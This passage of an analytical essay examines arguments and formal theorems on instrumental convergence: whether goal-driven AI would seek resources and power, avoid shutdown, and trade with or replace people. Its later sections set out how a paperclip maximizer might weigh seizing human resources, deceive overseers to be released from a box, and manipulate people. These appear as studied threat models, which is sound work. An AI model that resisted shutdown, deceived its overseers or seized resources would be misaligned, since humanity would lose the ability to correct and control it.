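Another reader suspected that Sia's liking for one world should tell us something about her liking for others, since worlds can share features. An agent that loves a world with a trillion paperclips will presumably love one with a trillion and one. In Gallow's model, it would probably like the second world less, because its liking for each world is drawn separately and the second draw is unlikely to be as high. Desires like that are nearly impossible to describe briefly, since a program of 1,000 bits couldn't record separate likes and dislikes for more than 1,000 worlds. The Arbital test would therefore leave out almost all of the desires that Gallow counts.

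Allowing similar worlds to have similar values could change the result in either direction. If the last 99 prizes were almost identical, Sia would effectively be comparing the first prize with one alternative, and her chance of waiting would fall from 99% to about 50%. But if she cared only about the number of paperclips, and resources let her add or remove more of them, she would want resources whether she loved or hated paperclips.

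Gallow agrees that the natural objection is to how he spreads probabilities over desires, and he asks critics which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair question, and the Arbital test answers it only partly, because it doesn't specify the language for describing goals. Gallow's results count against the view that rationality alone makes agents converge on seeking resources, whatever they want, but much less against Yudkowsky's claim, which is about goals with compact descriptions.

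### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin objects to a different step. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme levels of resources because doing so would promote almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what "promote" means here. The obvious definition, that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would, has a counterexample. Suppose a job applicant will get the post if he does nothing and lose it if he contacts the department. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

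Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal G if:

P(G | φ) > P(G | ψ)

Whether acquiring extreme resources promotes a goal also depends on the alternative. For almost any goal, it is better than acquiring nothing, but Sharadin thinks this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between the two. Similarly, nearly everyone would do better to eat human flesh than poison, but we don't fear our neighbours because of this, since they hardly ever face that choice. If extreme resources were also better than moderate ones for almost every goal, that would be dangerous in many more situations, but Sharadin denies that they are. For example, a shopper with a dollar is as likely to get a stick of gum as a shopper with a million dollars.

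Yudkowsky already makes the comparison Sharadin asks for. He compares plans that acquire resources with every plan that doesn't, not just with doing nothing. Extreme resources are better than moderate ones for a paperclip maximizer because it can make more paperclips with them. Sharadin remarks that with a guaranteed basic income, no agent would have to choose between extreme resources and none, but a paperclip maximizer with a basic income could still choose between moderate resources and extreme ones.

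A defender of Bostrom could also question Sharadin's gum example. A shopper who cares only about the probability of getting the gum might hire a bodyguard to raise his chances from 99.9% to 99.99%, much as the button-presser would build walls. But Sharadin's shopper wants the gum right now, so he has no time to hire anybody. The objection is much stronger for a shopper with no deadline.

Sharadin considers another account, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. Counting one more grain of sand brings the world closer to the goal of having counted them all. But having a million and one dollars fits the goal of having gum no better than having a million does, and Sharadin argues that extreme resources don't improve the fit unless they are part of the goal itself. This argument proves too much if we look only at the world just after the act, because then buying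 a plane ticket doesn't promote the goal of seeing one's sister either. If we look at everything that follows from the act, the ticket does promote that goal, but then gathering iron also promotes the goal of having paperclips. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the comparison between alternatives.

He has two replies about open-ended goals. One is that an agent may benefit from having extreme resources but not from pursuing them, because the pursuit is harder and can fail more disastrously. This is a real concern for the button-presser, but in the earlier illustration, even a one-in-a-million risk of disaster on each expedition would stop it only at about a thousand stars, which is more than a moderate level of resources.

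His other reply is that Bostrom would have to show that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are open-ended, and hasn't. A defender could argue that simpler goals are more probable, and that a goal is simpler without an instruction to stop. The defender would then have to explain why the goals of real superintelligences should follow that weighting rather than the one based on customers' orders.

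## What do the mathematical models prove?

A theorem can show exactly what one has to assume to conclude that an agent with a given goal will gather resources, but not how much weight each possible goal deserves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their 2016 model to make the assumptions behind Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments explicit. They admit that the mathematics isn't difficult and that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds those arguments obvious.

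### A universe of regions

The model universe has n regions, each in some state, and time passes in steps. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. An action changes the state of its own region and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent can always halt, which uses no resources, and every plan ends with the agent halting in every region.

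Resources include anything that makes more actions possible, such as a smelter if the agent needs one to turn ore into metal. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent's actions in a distant region no effect until it has spent the resources that stand for a spaceship.

The agent chooses the plan that leads to the highest utility, which is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

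Here sᵢ is the state of region i at the end of the plan. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state the region could be in. Anything the agent does there is then purely instrumental.

A null action is one that produces no new resources. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces new ones at least once. If it uses none, it is a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend solar panels to be an example of a cheap lunch. But their definition requires every step to return everything it uses, so a panel that takes years to generate the energy used to make it qualifies only if one step of the model lasts that long.

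Their Lemma 1 concerns a plan b that takes only null actions in region i. Suppose the agent is indifferent to that region, and that a cheap lunch there could run on resources that b doesn't need elsewhere. Let c be the same plan with the lunch added. Then c is possible, and:

U(c) = U(b)

So if b was the best plan, c is equally good. The lemma shows that the agent loses nothing by taking the resources, but not that the agent has a reason to prefer taking them.

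The main theorem adds the assumption that the resources are useful. Let u be the best result the agent could achieve outside region i without taking anything from it. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs for some plan b in the other regions, and that:

U(b) > u

If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal plan then includes at least one action that produces resources there. This is because a plan without such an action can't achieve more than u elsewhere, and region i contributes the same amount to the total either way.

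A further theorem covers an agent that does care about region i. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the values of its best and worst states. The conclusion still holds if:

U(b) > u + Δᵢ

Even if the lunch left the region in its worst possible state, the agent would gain more elsewhere than it lost there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, but the theorems guarantee only one resource-producing action per region, such as putting up one solar panel. The condition U(b) > u also assumes that more resources would help the agent, and whether they would was the hard question about the button-presser. The theorems do establish that if resources are useful and the agent recovers whatever it uses to get them, its indifference to a region won't stop it from taking resources there.

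### Burning bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result in a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region has m places, and each place holds a 0, a 1 or an X. At each step, the agent can burn one 0 or 1 in a region, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the sum, over all regions, of the number of 1s in the region times the region's weight. Suppose the agent gives region h no weight but cares about all the others, and the others start with at least m zeros. Then every best plan burns all the bits in h, or all but one.

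For example, suppose m = 5, h holds five 1s, and a second region holds five 0s, each worth 1 point if flipped. An agent that left h alone would have to get its energy by burning some of the bits it wanted to flip. It could burn two and flip two, scoring 2 and leaving the fifth bit useless. If it burned everything in h instead, it could flip all five and score 5.

The result changes gradually if the agent starts to care about h. Let each 1 in h be worth w:

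| Value of each 1 in h | What the best plan burns in h |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | All five bits |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | One bit |
| More than 1 | Nothing |

In the middle case, one unit of energy from h lets the agent flip the bit that would otherwise go to waste. After that, the trade is no longer worthwhile. Here u is 2, U(b) is 5 and Δ is 5w, so the theorem guarantees some interference whenever w is below 0.6. At w = 0.55 the guarantee holds, but the agent burns only one bit, so the theorem's "at least one action" can't be strengthened to "everything".

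A region that the agent values isn't necessarily safe either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine people living in region h who have their own preferences about its bits. If the agent gives h a high weight, it sets as many bits there as it can to 1 and burns most of the rest, which is unlikely to be exactly what the residents want.

### The four goals in the region model

The Bit Universe describes a paperclip maximizer well if all regions have equal weight and 1 stands for a paperclip, 0 for scrap metal and X for ash. The maximizer burns half of the scrap to turn the other half into clips. The main theorem doesn't apply, because the maximizer isn't indifferent to any region. The theorem for agents that care about a region applies only if the region's resources could make more clips elsewhere than the region itself could hold, which will often be false. But the maximizer still changes every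 region, because almost all of the scrap ends up as clips or ash. The same is true of a diamond maximizer, with carbon in place of scrap.

The button-presser is indifferent to every region except the one with the button, so whatever it does elsewhere is purely instrumental. The main theorem doesn't apply if a brick will hold the button down until the end, even though the button-presser looks like its ideal case. Nothing in the model happens by chance, so the machine already has the best possible result, and no plan b can satisfy U(b) > u. By Lemma 1, it could gather stars without losing anything, but it could just as well leave them alone. Comets don't change this, because regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, so a comet can't fly from one region into another.

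We can repair the model by treating the button's defences as part of the state of its region and setting the utility of that state to the expected duration that the defences provide. With the numbers used earlier, every further star raises the total, and the main theorem implies that the machine takes something from each star that offers a cheap lunch. However, the model still can't represent an expedition that puts the button at risk, the danger that limited this machine's expansion earlier.

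The flourishing-civilization optimizer cares about the inhabited region, so Δ is large there. Suppose the best and worst states of a planet differ by 10 billion quality-adjusted life years. If the planet's resources could support 50 billion more life years elsewhere, every optimal plan takes something from it. If they could support only 5 billion more, the theorem doesn't settle what the machine does. Taking something may be harmless, as with putting solar panels in orbit. A sum over regions also describes this goal poorly, because a person's happiness may depend on a sister in another region.

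Only the final state counts in the model, which doesn't match any of the four goals. A paperclip maximizer could leave everything as ore until just before the end, and the button-presser could release the button as long as it was down again at the last moment. To make earlier states matter, one could give each region a counter that rises while a clip exists or the button is down, and let the agent value the final count. But all the sets in the model are finite, so the counter needs a maximum. The agent could then complete its goal, whereas the original goals were insatiable because they could never be completed.

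### One outcome against three

The region model starts with an agent whose utility function we know. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) instead asks which actions would be best under most of the goals an agent might have. It uses a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward.

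Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single outcome, L, where it stays forever. The right branch leads to a junction, from which it can go to R₁, R₂ or R₃ and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If the agent is so patient that only where it ends up matters, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so going right is best three times in four. An agent with no patience would compare only the rewards at L and the junction, and would be equally likely to go either way.

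Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on how the rewards are drawn. They start with any reward function and count the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the four outcomes, there are 24 arrangements. L gets the 4 in six of them, so going right is best in the other 18.

The general theorem compares sets of long-run patterns. An agent may settle in one state or go round a cycle, and a pattern records the share of its time that it ends up spending in each state. Let D and D′ be two sets of patterns that the agent can reach. If D contains a copy of D′, then for any reward function, and for a perfectly patient agent:

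(arrangements in which D is better than D′) ≥ (arrangements in which D′ is better than D)

The symmetry condition is that D contains a "copy" of D′, meaning that swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest where they are, turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D. Any other pattern that could be the agent's best choice must also have no states in common with those in D and D′.

At the fork, D′ contains only "stay at L", and D contains staying at R₁, R₂ or R₃. Swapping L with R₁ turns D′ into part of D. Swapping their rewards therefore matches each of the six arrangements in which L has the highest reward with one in which R₁ does. The other 12 arrangements, in which R₂ or R₃ has the highest reward, also favour right but have no match among those that favour left. The theorem guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favour right as left, and a further clause establishes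 that the reverse isn't true in general. The figure of three in four comes from counting the arrangements in this case, where 18 of 24 favour right.

A corollary is that most arrangements of the rewards make it best for an agent to avoid being switched off, provided it could otherwise end up in any of several final states. This is because an agent that is switched off stays in one state forever. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. A player caught by a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of rewarding the states of the game therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

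The choice has to be hard to reverse. If the agent could walk back from L to the fork, going left would rule out nothing. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about power, which they define as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could earn from a given state onwards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ measures patience on a scale from 0 to 1, V* is the total discounted reward under the best policy, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. If rewards are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a patient agent has a power of 1/2 at L and 3/4 at the junction. But if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power at one differs from its power at the other by at most 1 − γ, which is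 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

Seeking power can also delay an agent in reaching its goal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small map on which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state gives access to one extra outcome, but the route through it to the other two is longer. With random rewards, the move towards greater power is best only a third of the time.

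Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't claim to have proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Their theorem covers only which states an agent can reach, and doesn't include resources. It also counts very strange goals. A paperclip maximizer's rewards rise with the number of clips, but rearranging those rewards might give the highest to a universe with three paperclips and the next highest to one with a trillion. Nearly all such rearrangements would be impossible to describe briefly, like the random desires in Gallow's model, so the theorem doesn't directly support Yudkowsky's claim about compact goals.

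### Longer menus

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a result that needs less structure. He works with decision trees, which branch at choices and chance events and end in final outcomes. From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, or assignments of probabilities to outcomes. Roughly, a larger set means more power. He assumes that the agent's utility function is random in the sense that no outcome is favoured in advance and no range of utilities is ruled out. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that liking one outcome is independent of liking another.

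In the simplest comparison, one position offers everything that another does and something more. Suppose an agent can choose a menu with tea and coffee or one with tea, coffee and juice. If it likes juice best, it takes the longer menu. Otherwise both menus are equally good, and it tosses a coin. If it always has a single favorite, and each drink is equally likely to be that favorite, it takes the longer menu with a probability of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Tarsney proves that when one set of lotteries includes all of another and more, the probability of choosing the larger set is always above one half.

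An agent is certain to choose a larger set of options if it extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose a weak position lets an agent give any one of three outcomes a 50% probability, with 25% for each of the others, while a strong position lets it give any one outcome 80%, with 10% for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes would choose the strong position, and so would all four machines if resources improved their prospects in this way. An agent that valued one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would even accept a risk of up to 37.5% of getting nothing to reach the strong position, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

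Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to working like this, but he thinks real choices seldom do, because most close off some possibilities while opening others. He therefore also compares positions that offer different outcomes, by checking whether one set of lotteries would include the other if the outcomes were relabelled. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always more likely.

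For example, suppose option A gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Option B lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. B's first lottery is A with the first two outcomes swapped, and its second shifts even more probability from the first outcome to the second. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second chooses A, and one with the opposite preference chooses B. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to choose B.

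Some positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule one out and leave each of the others a probability of 1/3. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leave each of the others at 1/6. An easily pleased agent, which values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, does better in A, where its expected value is 1 rather than 5/6. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, does better in B, where its expected value is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Tarsney uses an example of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what a random agent would choose, since the prediction requires knowing something about the goals.

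The button-presser and the paperclip maximizer both have a use for power, but for different kinds. The button-presser with its brick already in place resembles the agent whose goal is easy to satisfy, since it mainly needs to prevent a few disasters. The paperclip maximizer's goal is much harder to satisfy, because almost every arrangement of matter contains few paperclips.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer could be in a better position, whatever its goal, and coming close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a superintelligence that can spread through the stars unopposed. The theorems predict much less in a world with many agents of similar strength, where none can hope to get close to absolute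 power and seeking power is dangerous.

The models also don't imply that one agent's gain is another's loss. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept any topping one of them suggests. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way.

### What the proofs take for granted

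The three models differ in what they leave out:

| | Region model | Reward model | Decision-tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | An agent takes something from a region if this helps enough elsewhere | The larger set of outcomes is better in at least as many arrangements of rewards | An agent with a random goal is more likely to choose a strictly larger set of lotteries |
| Extra resources | Never harmful | Absent, except as access to states | Absent, except as access to lotteries |
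| Opponents | Part of a region, with predictable responses | Part of the map, with fixed responses | Chance events |
| The world | Regions linked only by the agent's resources | A finite number of fully visible states | A finite tree with known probabilities |
| The agent | Always finds the best plan | Always finds the best policy | Always maximizes expected utility |

The most important difference for the button-presser is how the models treat losses. In the region model, a "cheap lunch" is by definition a plan that recovers at least the resources it uses. In the reward model, a perfectly patient agent ignores any losses before it settles into its final state or cycle of states. Tarsney can include losses and risks in a decision tree, but his theorem then shows only that an agent would accept a small enough risk for the right kind of power, not that a real risk would be small enough.

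The assumption of perfect planning matters most for agents weaker than the four machines. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two rooms. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10 to the power 10¹⁰. An optimal agent has more power in the second room. An agent that learns by trial and error has more power in the first, because it would almost certainly find only one outcome in the second. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise concede that perfect maximization amounts to near-omniscience. They expect a strong but imperfect planner to strip a region of resources if it can work out how, but their theorems don't show when it could.

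An imperfect agent could also harm itself by accident. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that the region model leaves out breakdowns and ignorance, which are worse in combination. A machine that relies on power stations and chip factories it doesn't fully understand might destroy something it needs, so it could have reason to be gentle with everyone around it. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this is an argument against killing humans suddenly, but not against gradually automating their work. Neyer's objection seems strongest for a machine that still needs outside help with repairs, since a superintelligence that could build and repair everything it used would have much less reason to be gentle.

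### From theorems to predictions

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. Thorstad's later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), makes three objections to the reward model. Like Gallow, he distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it. He thinks the case for catastrophe needs a stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he doesn't think the theorems establish it.

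He objects that the corollary about shutdown doesn't explain why a machine would try to disempower humanity. If a machine were already trying, its reluctance to be switched off would explain only why people couldn't easily stop it. Seeking power in the formula's sense doesn't explain the attempt either, since an agent that wants to drink green tea or save the whales could also put itself in a better position to achieve its goals. This seems right about the theorem, though a machine might also disempower people to stop them from switching it off. That would depend on how hard it is to stop them by other means, which the reward model doesn't include.

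Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it might count sheep. Suppose we replace L, at the fork described earlier, with four connected dream states in which the agent can stay or move about. The left branch now has four resting places and the right has three, so with random rewards the left is best four times in seven, and most agents would apparently choose Dreamland.

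Thorstad argues that if that prediction is correct, we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all the dream states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer. The number of states matters only if the agent might care about the differences between them, as the four machines illustrate. A paperclip maximizer would find no paperclips in any of the dreams, however many there were, and a button-presser would care only about what happened to its button in the meantime.

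His remaining objection is that what an agent would do with rearranged values tells us little about what it will do with its own. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Turning a count of rearrangements into a probability requires knowing how the agent came to have its values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

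Thorstad adds that a superintelligence wouldn't need perfect moral learning or perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon also applies here, because a machine could reach this moral conclusion and still not act on it.

The objection about rearranged values doesn't affect the region model, because its theorems apply to one agent with one utility function and don't rely on counting goals. Anyone who rejects their conclusion has to reject one of their conditions. For the button-presser, one could deny that another star would make the button any safer, or that the machine could acquire it without risk. For the civilization optimizer, one could argue that it values what it would gain elsewhere less than the people it would disturb.

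## Would a paperclip maximizer do better by trading with people?

A paperclip maximizer doesn't value people, but it might still have a reason to keep them alive and treat them well if they could help it make paperclips. Most shoppers likewise pay for their bread without caring much about the baker.

### The case for cooperation

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall expected AI systems to become more ethical as they became more intelligent. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he argues that people have become better by becoming smarter, and that AIs without our animal heritage would grow better and wiser than us. In *Ethics for Machines*, he thought that within 50 years AIs might be essentially the only moral creatures, and that people would have to learn morality from them. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he also expected powerful AIs to behave ethically because they would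 gain from trade. This reason could apply even to a paperclip maximizer, since trade might get it more paperclips.

The AI researcher Mark Waser reached a similar conclusion. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2009) describes ethical behaviour as an attractor for goal-driven systems, meaning a pattern they tend to settle into. He thinks people behave badly only when they don't look far enough ahead. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser (2014) adds that ignoring other people's interests usually works only briefly, before they retaliate.

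Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, doubt that intelligence leads to kindness by this route or any other. According to Waser, they reply that an AI might be too powerful for the villagers to threaten. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) gives Joshua Fox's reasoning in more detail. An agent that is kind only as a means to something else will stay kind only if others can monitor, punish and reward it, and people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence.

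Waser answered that many diverse minds work better than one immense mind, so a sociable AI would eventually do better even if nobody could threaten it. But a paperclip maximizer that wanted diverse colleagues could build a thousand different minds that all wanted paperclips. Waser also conceded that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He therefore wanted designers to give AIs moral emotions that the AIs couldn't remove, but the paperclip maximizer hasn't been given any.

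In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) hopes and expects that AIs will leave the Earth for good, just as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. He points out that humans are adapted to a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe.

The Earth could supply less than one part in 10²⁷ of the 10⁵⁵ clips that Yudkowsky imagines. But a paperclip maximizer's utility function is linear, so each of those clips would count as much as any other. The Earth would also be the nearest large supply of material for the machine's first probes. Tipler thinks AIs might take the Moon and Mars apart. Millions of people still live in the Rift Valley, even though humans have spread across the world.

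In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun offers a different kind of consolation. He suspects that a world devoted to paperclips would be surprisingly rich. It would need interplanetary missions, new ways of processing metal, enough intelligence to coordinate everything, and perhaps play and art to sustain creative thought. If its machines ran different software, some might learn to cooperate and form communities, with something like friendship and hatred. Evolution, similarly, favoured whatever replicated best, and the results included science and music.

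Arun claims only that the universe might not be barren without us. He doesn't claim that people would share in any of this. He says they might no longer exist, and that this would plainly be a catastrophe for humanity.

Even this depends on how firmly the machine keeps control. Arun notes that without a central authority, machines that put slightly more energy into copying themselves and slightly less into paperclips would gradually take over. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would foresee this and try to prevent it. He compares a civilization with a central authority to a single body, in which rogue machines survive like cancer cells when removing them takes more resources than tolerating them. Science would probably flourish in such a world because it helps to make paperclips. Art and friendship would survive only if they were equally useful or escaped the controller's notice.

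### Looking for a better plan

Yudkowsky answers the hope for cooperation in Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*. He argues that for a kind plan that produces some paperclips, there will generally be an unkind plan that produces more. If π₀ is leaving people alone, π₁ is cooperating with them and π₂ is the unkind plan, he expects:

E[U | π₂] > E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀]

Arguments for cooperation usually show only that a paperclip maximizer would do better by trading with people than by not trading. But a maximizer wants the best plan, not just a useful one, so it will keep looking until it finds a plan that works better than trading.

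Yudkowsky argues, for example, that a paperclip maximizer wouldn't keep people around just because their varied lives might lead them to make a good suggestion. It would learn more, he says, by taking human brains apart, storing the information in them, and simulating many more kinds of agents in many more situations. It could also choose situations relevant to paperclips, which most human lives aren't.

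A careful machine might wait to destroy the originals until it was sure its copies were complete. But that would protect people only until the copying was reliable, and the machine wouldn't need to keep them in conditions they liked.

Yudkowsky thinks people find kind plans convincing because they imagine the machine as somebody they could persuade. He compares them to an employee who argues that a raise would be good for the company, but immediately sees problems with new computers when the boss suggests they might help more. To avoid this, he suggests imagining a time machine that emits whatever signals will lead to the most paperclips. There is nobody to persuade, so the only question is which signals those are.

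He also recommends studying the mistakes of biologists before the 1960s, who often argued that natural selection would produce pleasant results, such as animals that limited their own breeding to protect the environment. This is good advice for avoiding wishful thinking, but someone who expects a catastrophe may have the opposite bias and be too quick to find fault with any plan that is kind to people. Whether π₂ is better depends on what the maximizer would lose and gain under each plan.

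### Trade in numbers

Yudkowsky's other example is trade. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage explains how two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose an hour of the machine's time produces 1,000 paperclips or 500 meals, while an hour of a person's work produces ten paperclips or one meal. The machine is far better at both, but it could make only two paperclips in the time it takes to make a meal, while the person could make ten. If they agree to trade five paperclips for each meal, the person can spend an hour making ten paperclips and exchange them for two meals, twice what she could have produced herself. The machine gives up four paperclips to make the meals and receives ten, so it gains six for each hour she works, or 60 a day if she works ten hours.

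So the machine does better by trading with people than by leaving them idle. But it could also take a person's land, house and body, and use them to build and run more paperclip machinery. Suppose this would produce 1,000 paperclips a day.

| What the machine does | Gain per person per day |
|---|---|
| Leaves people alone | 0 paperclips |
| Trades at five paperclips per meal | 60 paperclips |
| Trades at the best price people would accept | Just under 80 paperclips |
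| Replaces people with machinery | 1,000 paperclips |

Trade loses to replacement even at the best price, because people wouldn't pay more than ten paperclips for a meal they could produce in the time it takes them to make ten paperclips. Ricardo's law doesn't rule out replacement, because it compares trading with not trading when both sides keep what they own. It doesn't establish whether the stronger side would respect the weaker side's property.

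The figure of 1,000 is invented, but people use resources inefficiently by a machine's standards. The food a person eats in a day contains roughly as much energy as the sunlight that reaches one square metre of land in that time. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels that covered this land and captured a fifth of the light would collect about 400 times as much energy as the person eats.

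### The cost of taking by force

Replacing people might be expensive or dangerous. Let T be the number of paperclips the machine would gain from trade and R the number it would gain from replacing people. An attempt to seize their resources costs C. It fails with probability p, in which case the machine gets none of R and loses a further L, perhaps because people destroy its factories. Trade is better if:

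T > (1 − p)R − C − pL

Solving for p gives:

p > (R − T − C)/(R + L)

If T is 60, R is 1,000 and C is 100, the machine's choice depends on how much it could lose:

| Further loss if seizure fails (L) | The machine trades if the risk of failure is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 42% |
| 20,000 | 4% |

Waser's villagers can therefore be a serious deterrent. A machine that could lose everything it had built would accept a poor bargain to avoid even a small risk of that loss. Yudkowsky's argument works best for a superintelligence that nobody can oppose. For such a machine, p is close to zero, so it would trade only if C were above 940. The region model also implies that an agent trades only while trade gains it more than force would.

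But the risk of a failed attack may fall over time. Suppose L is 20,000 and an attack today has a 20% chance of failing. The machine would lose 3,300 paperclips on average by attacking, so it trades. If it used its profits to become stronger until the risk was only 1%, it would gain 690 on average by attacking, compared with 60 by trading. People would have had a good trading partner for some years, but their trade would have helped it prepare to replace them.

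People who foresaw this could demand a guarantee, such as a deposit that the machine would lose if it attacked, even if the attack succeeded. With a 1% risk of failure, the deposit would have to be worth more than 630 paperclips to make trade the better choice. Somebody would have to hold the deposit where the machine couldn't seize it, which is difficult if the machine is stronger than everyone else.

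### Rivals of similar power

Another superintelligence might be strong enough to hold the deposit. A paperclip maximizer would also have more reason to bargain with it, because fighting an equal uses up a lot of resources. Suppose two superintelligences want the same 100 stars, and a war would destroy 20 of them and leave the winner with 80. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect 40 stars from fighting, so both would do better to split the stars evenly and get 50 each.

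They might still fight. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that risking conflict can be the best strategy given what each side knows beforehand, even though some agreement would have left both better off. If both superintelligences in the example thought they had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 56 stars from a war. No agreement could give them both that many, because there are only 100.

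Even if the two superintelligences made peace, their agreement wouldn't necessarily protect people, because they can trade with each other and neither needs human workers. People would be safer if one of them cared about people for their own sake, like Carlsmith's nice superintelligence, and was willing to give the other something in return for leaving people alone. People might also be safer if both sides needed their support, but this would last only while the two were evenly matched.

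### Decision theory and a few spare stars

Some people hope that the way a paperclip maximizer makes decisions would lead it to be generous even if nobody could enforce a bargain. The idea comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets two million paperclips if both cooperate and one million if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets three million.

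A player who refuses to cooperate gains a million paperclips whatever the other does. But if both players know that they reason the same way, they can expect to make the same choice, so each does better by cooperating, which is the right choice under functional decision theory. Some hope that a superintelligence following such a theory would also cooperate with humanity, perhaps by leaving people a few stars in return for building it.

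Nate Soares argues in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that a paperclip maximizer would not do better by trading with people. It would cooperate only when the other player's choice depends on its own, and only because it gets more paperclips that way. Against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it would defect and take the larger payoff. Soares thinks people who launch a superintelligence without knowing what it will do are in the same position as the rock.

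He imagines people who have a paperclip maximizer locked in a box and offer to release it if it promises them half the universe. They inspect its code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise. On average that gives them a quarter of the universe, which sounds better than what they could expect from the next laboratory's AI, so they let it out. But they would also have released a machine that was planning to cheat, because they couldn't tell the difference, so the machine gains nothing by being honest.

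Let a be the probability that people would release the machine if it were going to keep its promise, and b the probability that they would release it if it were going to cheat. If it has promised them a share s of the universe, honesty gets it more paperclips only if:

a(1 − s) > b

A paperclip maximizer would do better by honestly offering people half the universe in exchange for its release only if they were more than twice as likely to release an honest machine as a dishonest one. Soares thinks anyone who understood its mind well enough to tell the difference could probably build an AI that helped them without a bargain. In practice, he expects the machine to manipulate people into releasing it long before they reached that point.

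The condition is much easier to meet when the share is small. Soares's imaginary opponent asks for a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so a and b could be almost equal. Soares replies that a superintelligence could study the people who released it and become almost certain that they had overlooked whatever would have revealed its plans. It would need to be as confident as if it were predicting about 80 coin tosses in a row, which he thinks is feasible with the resources of a star.

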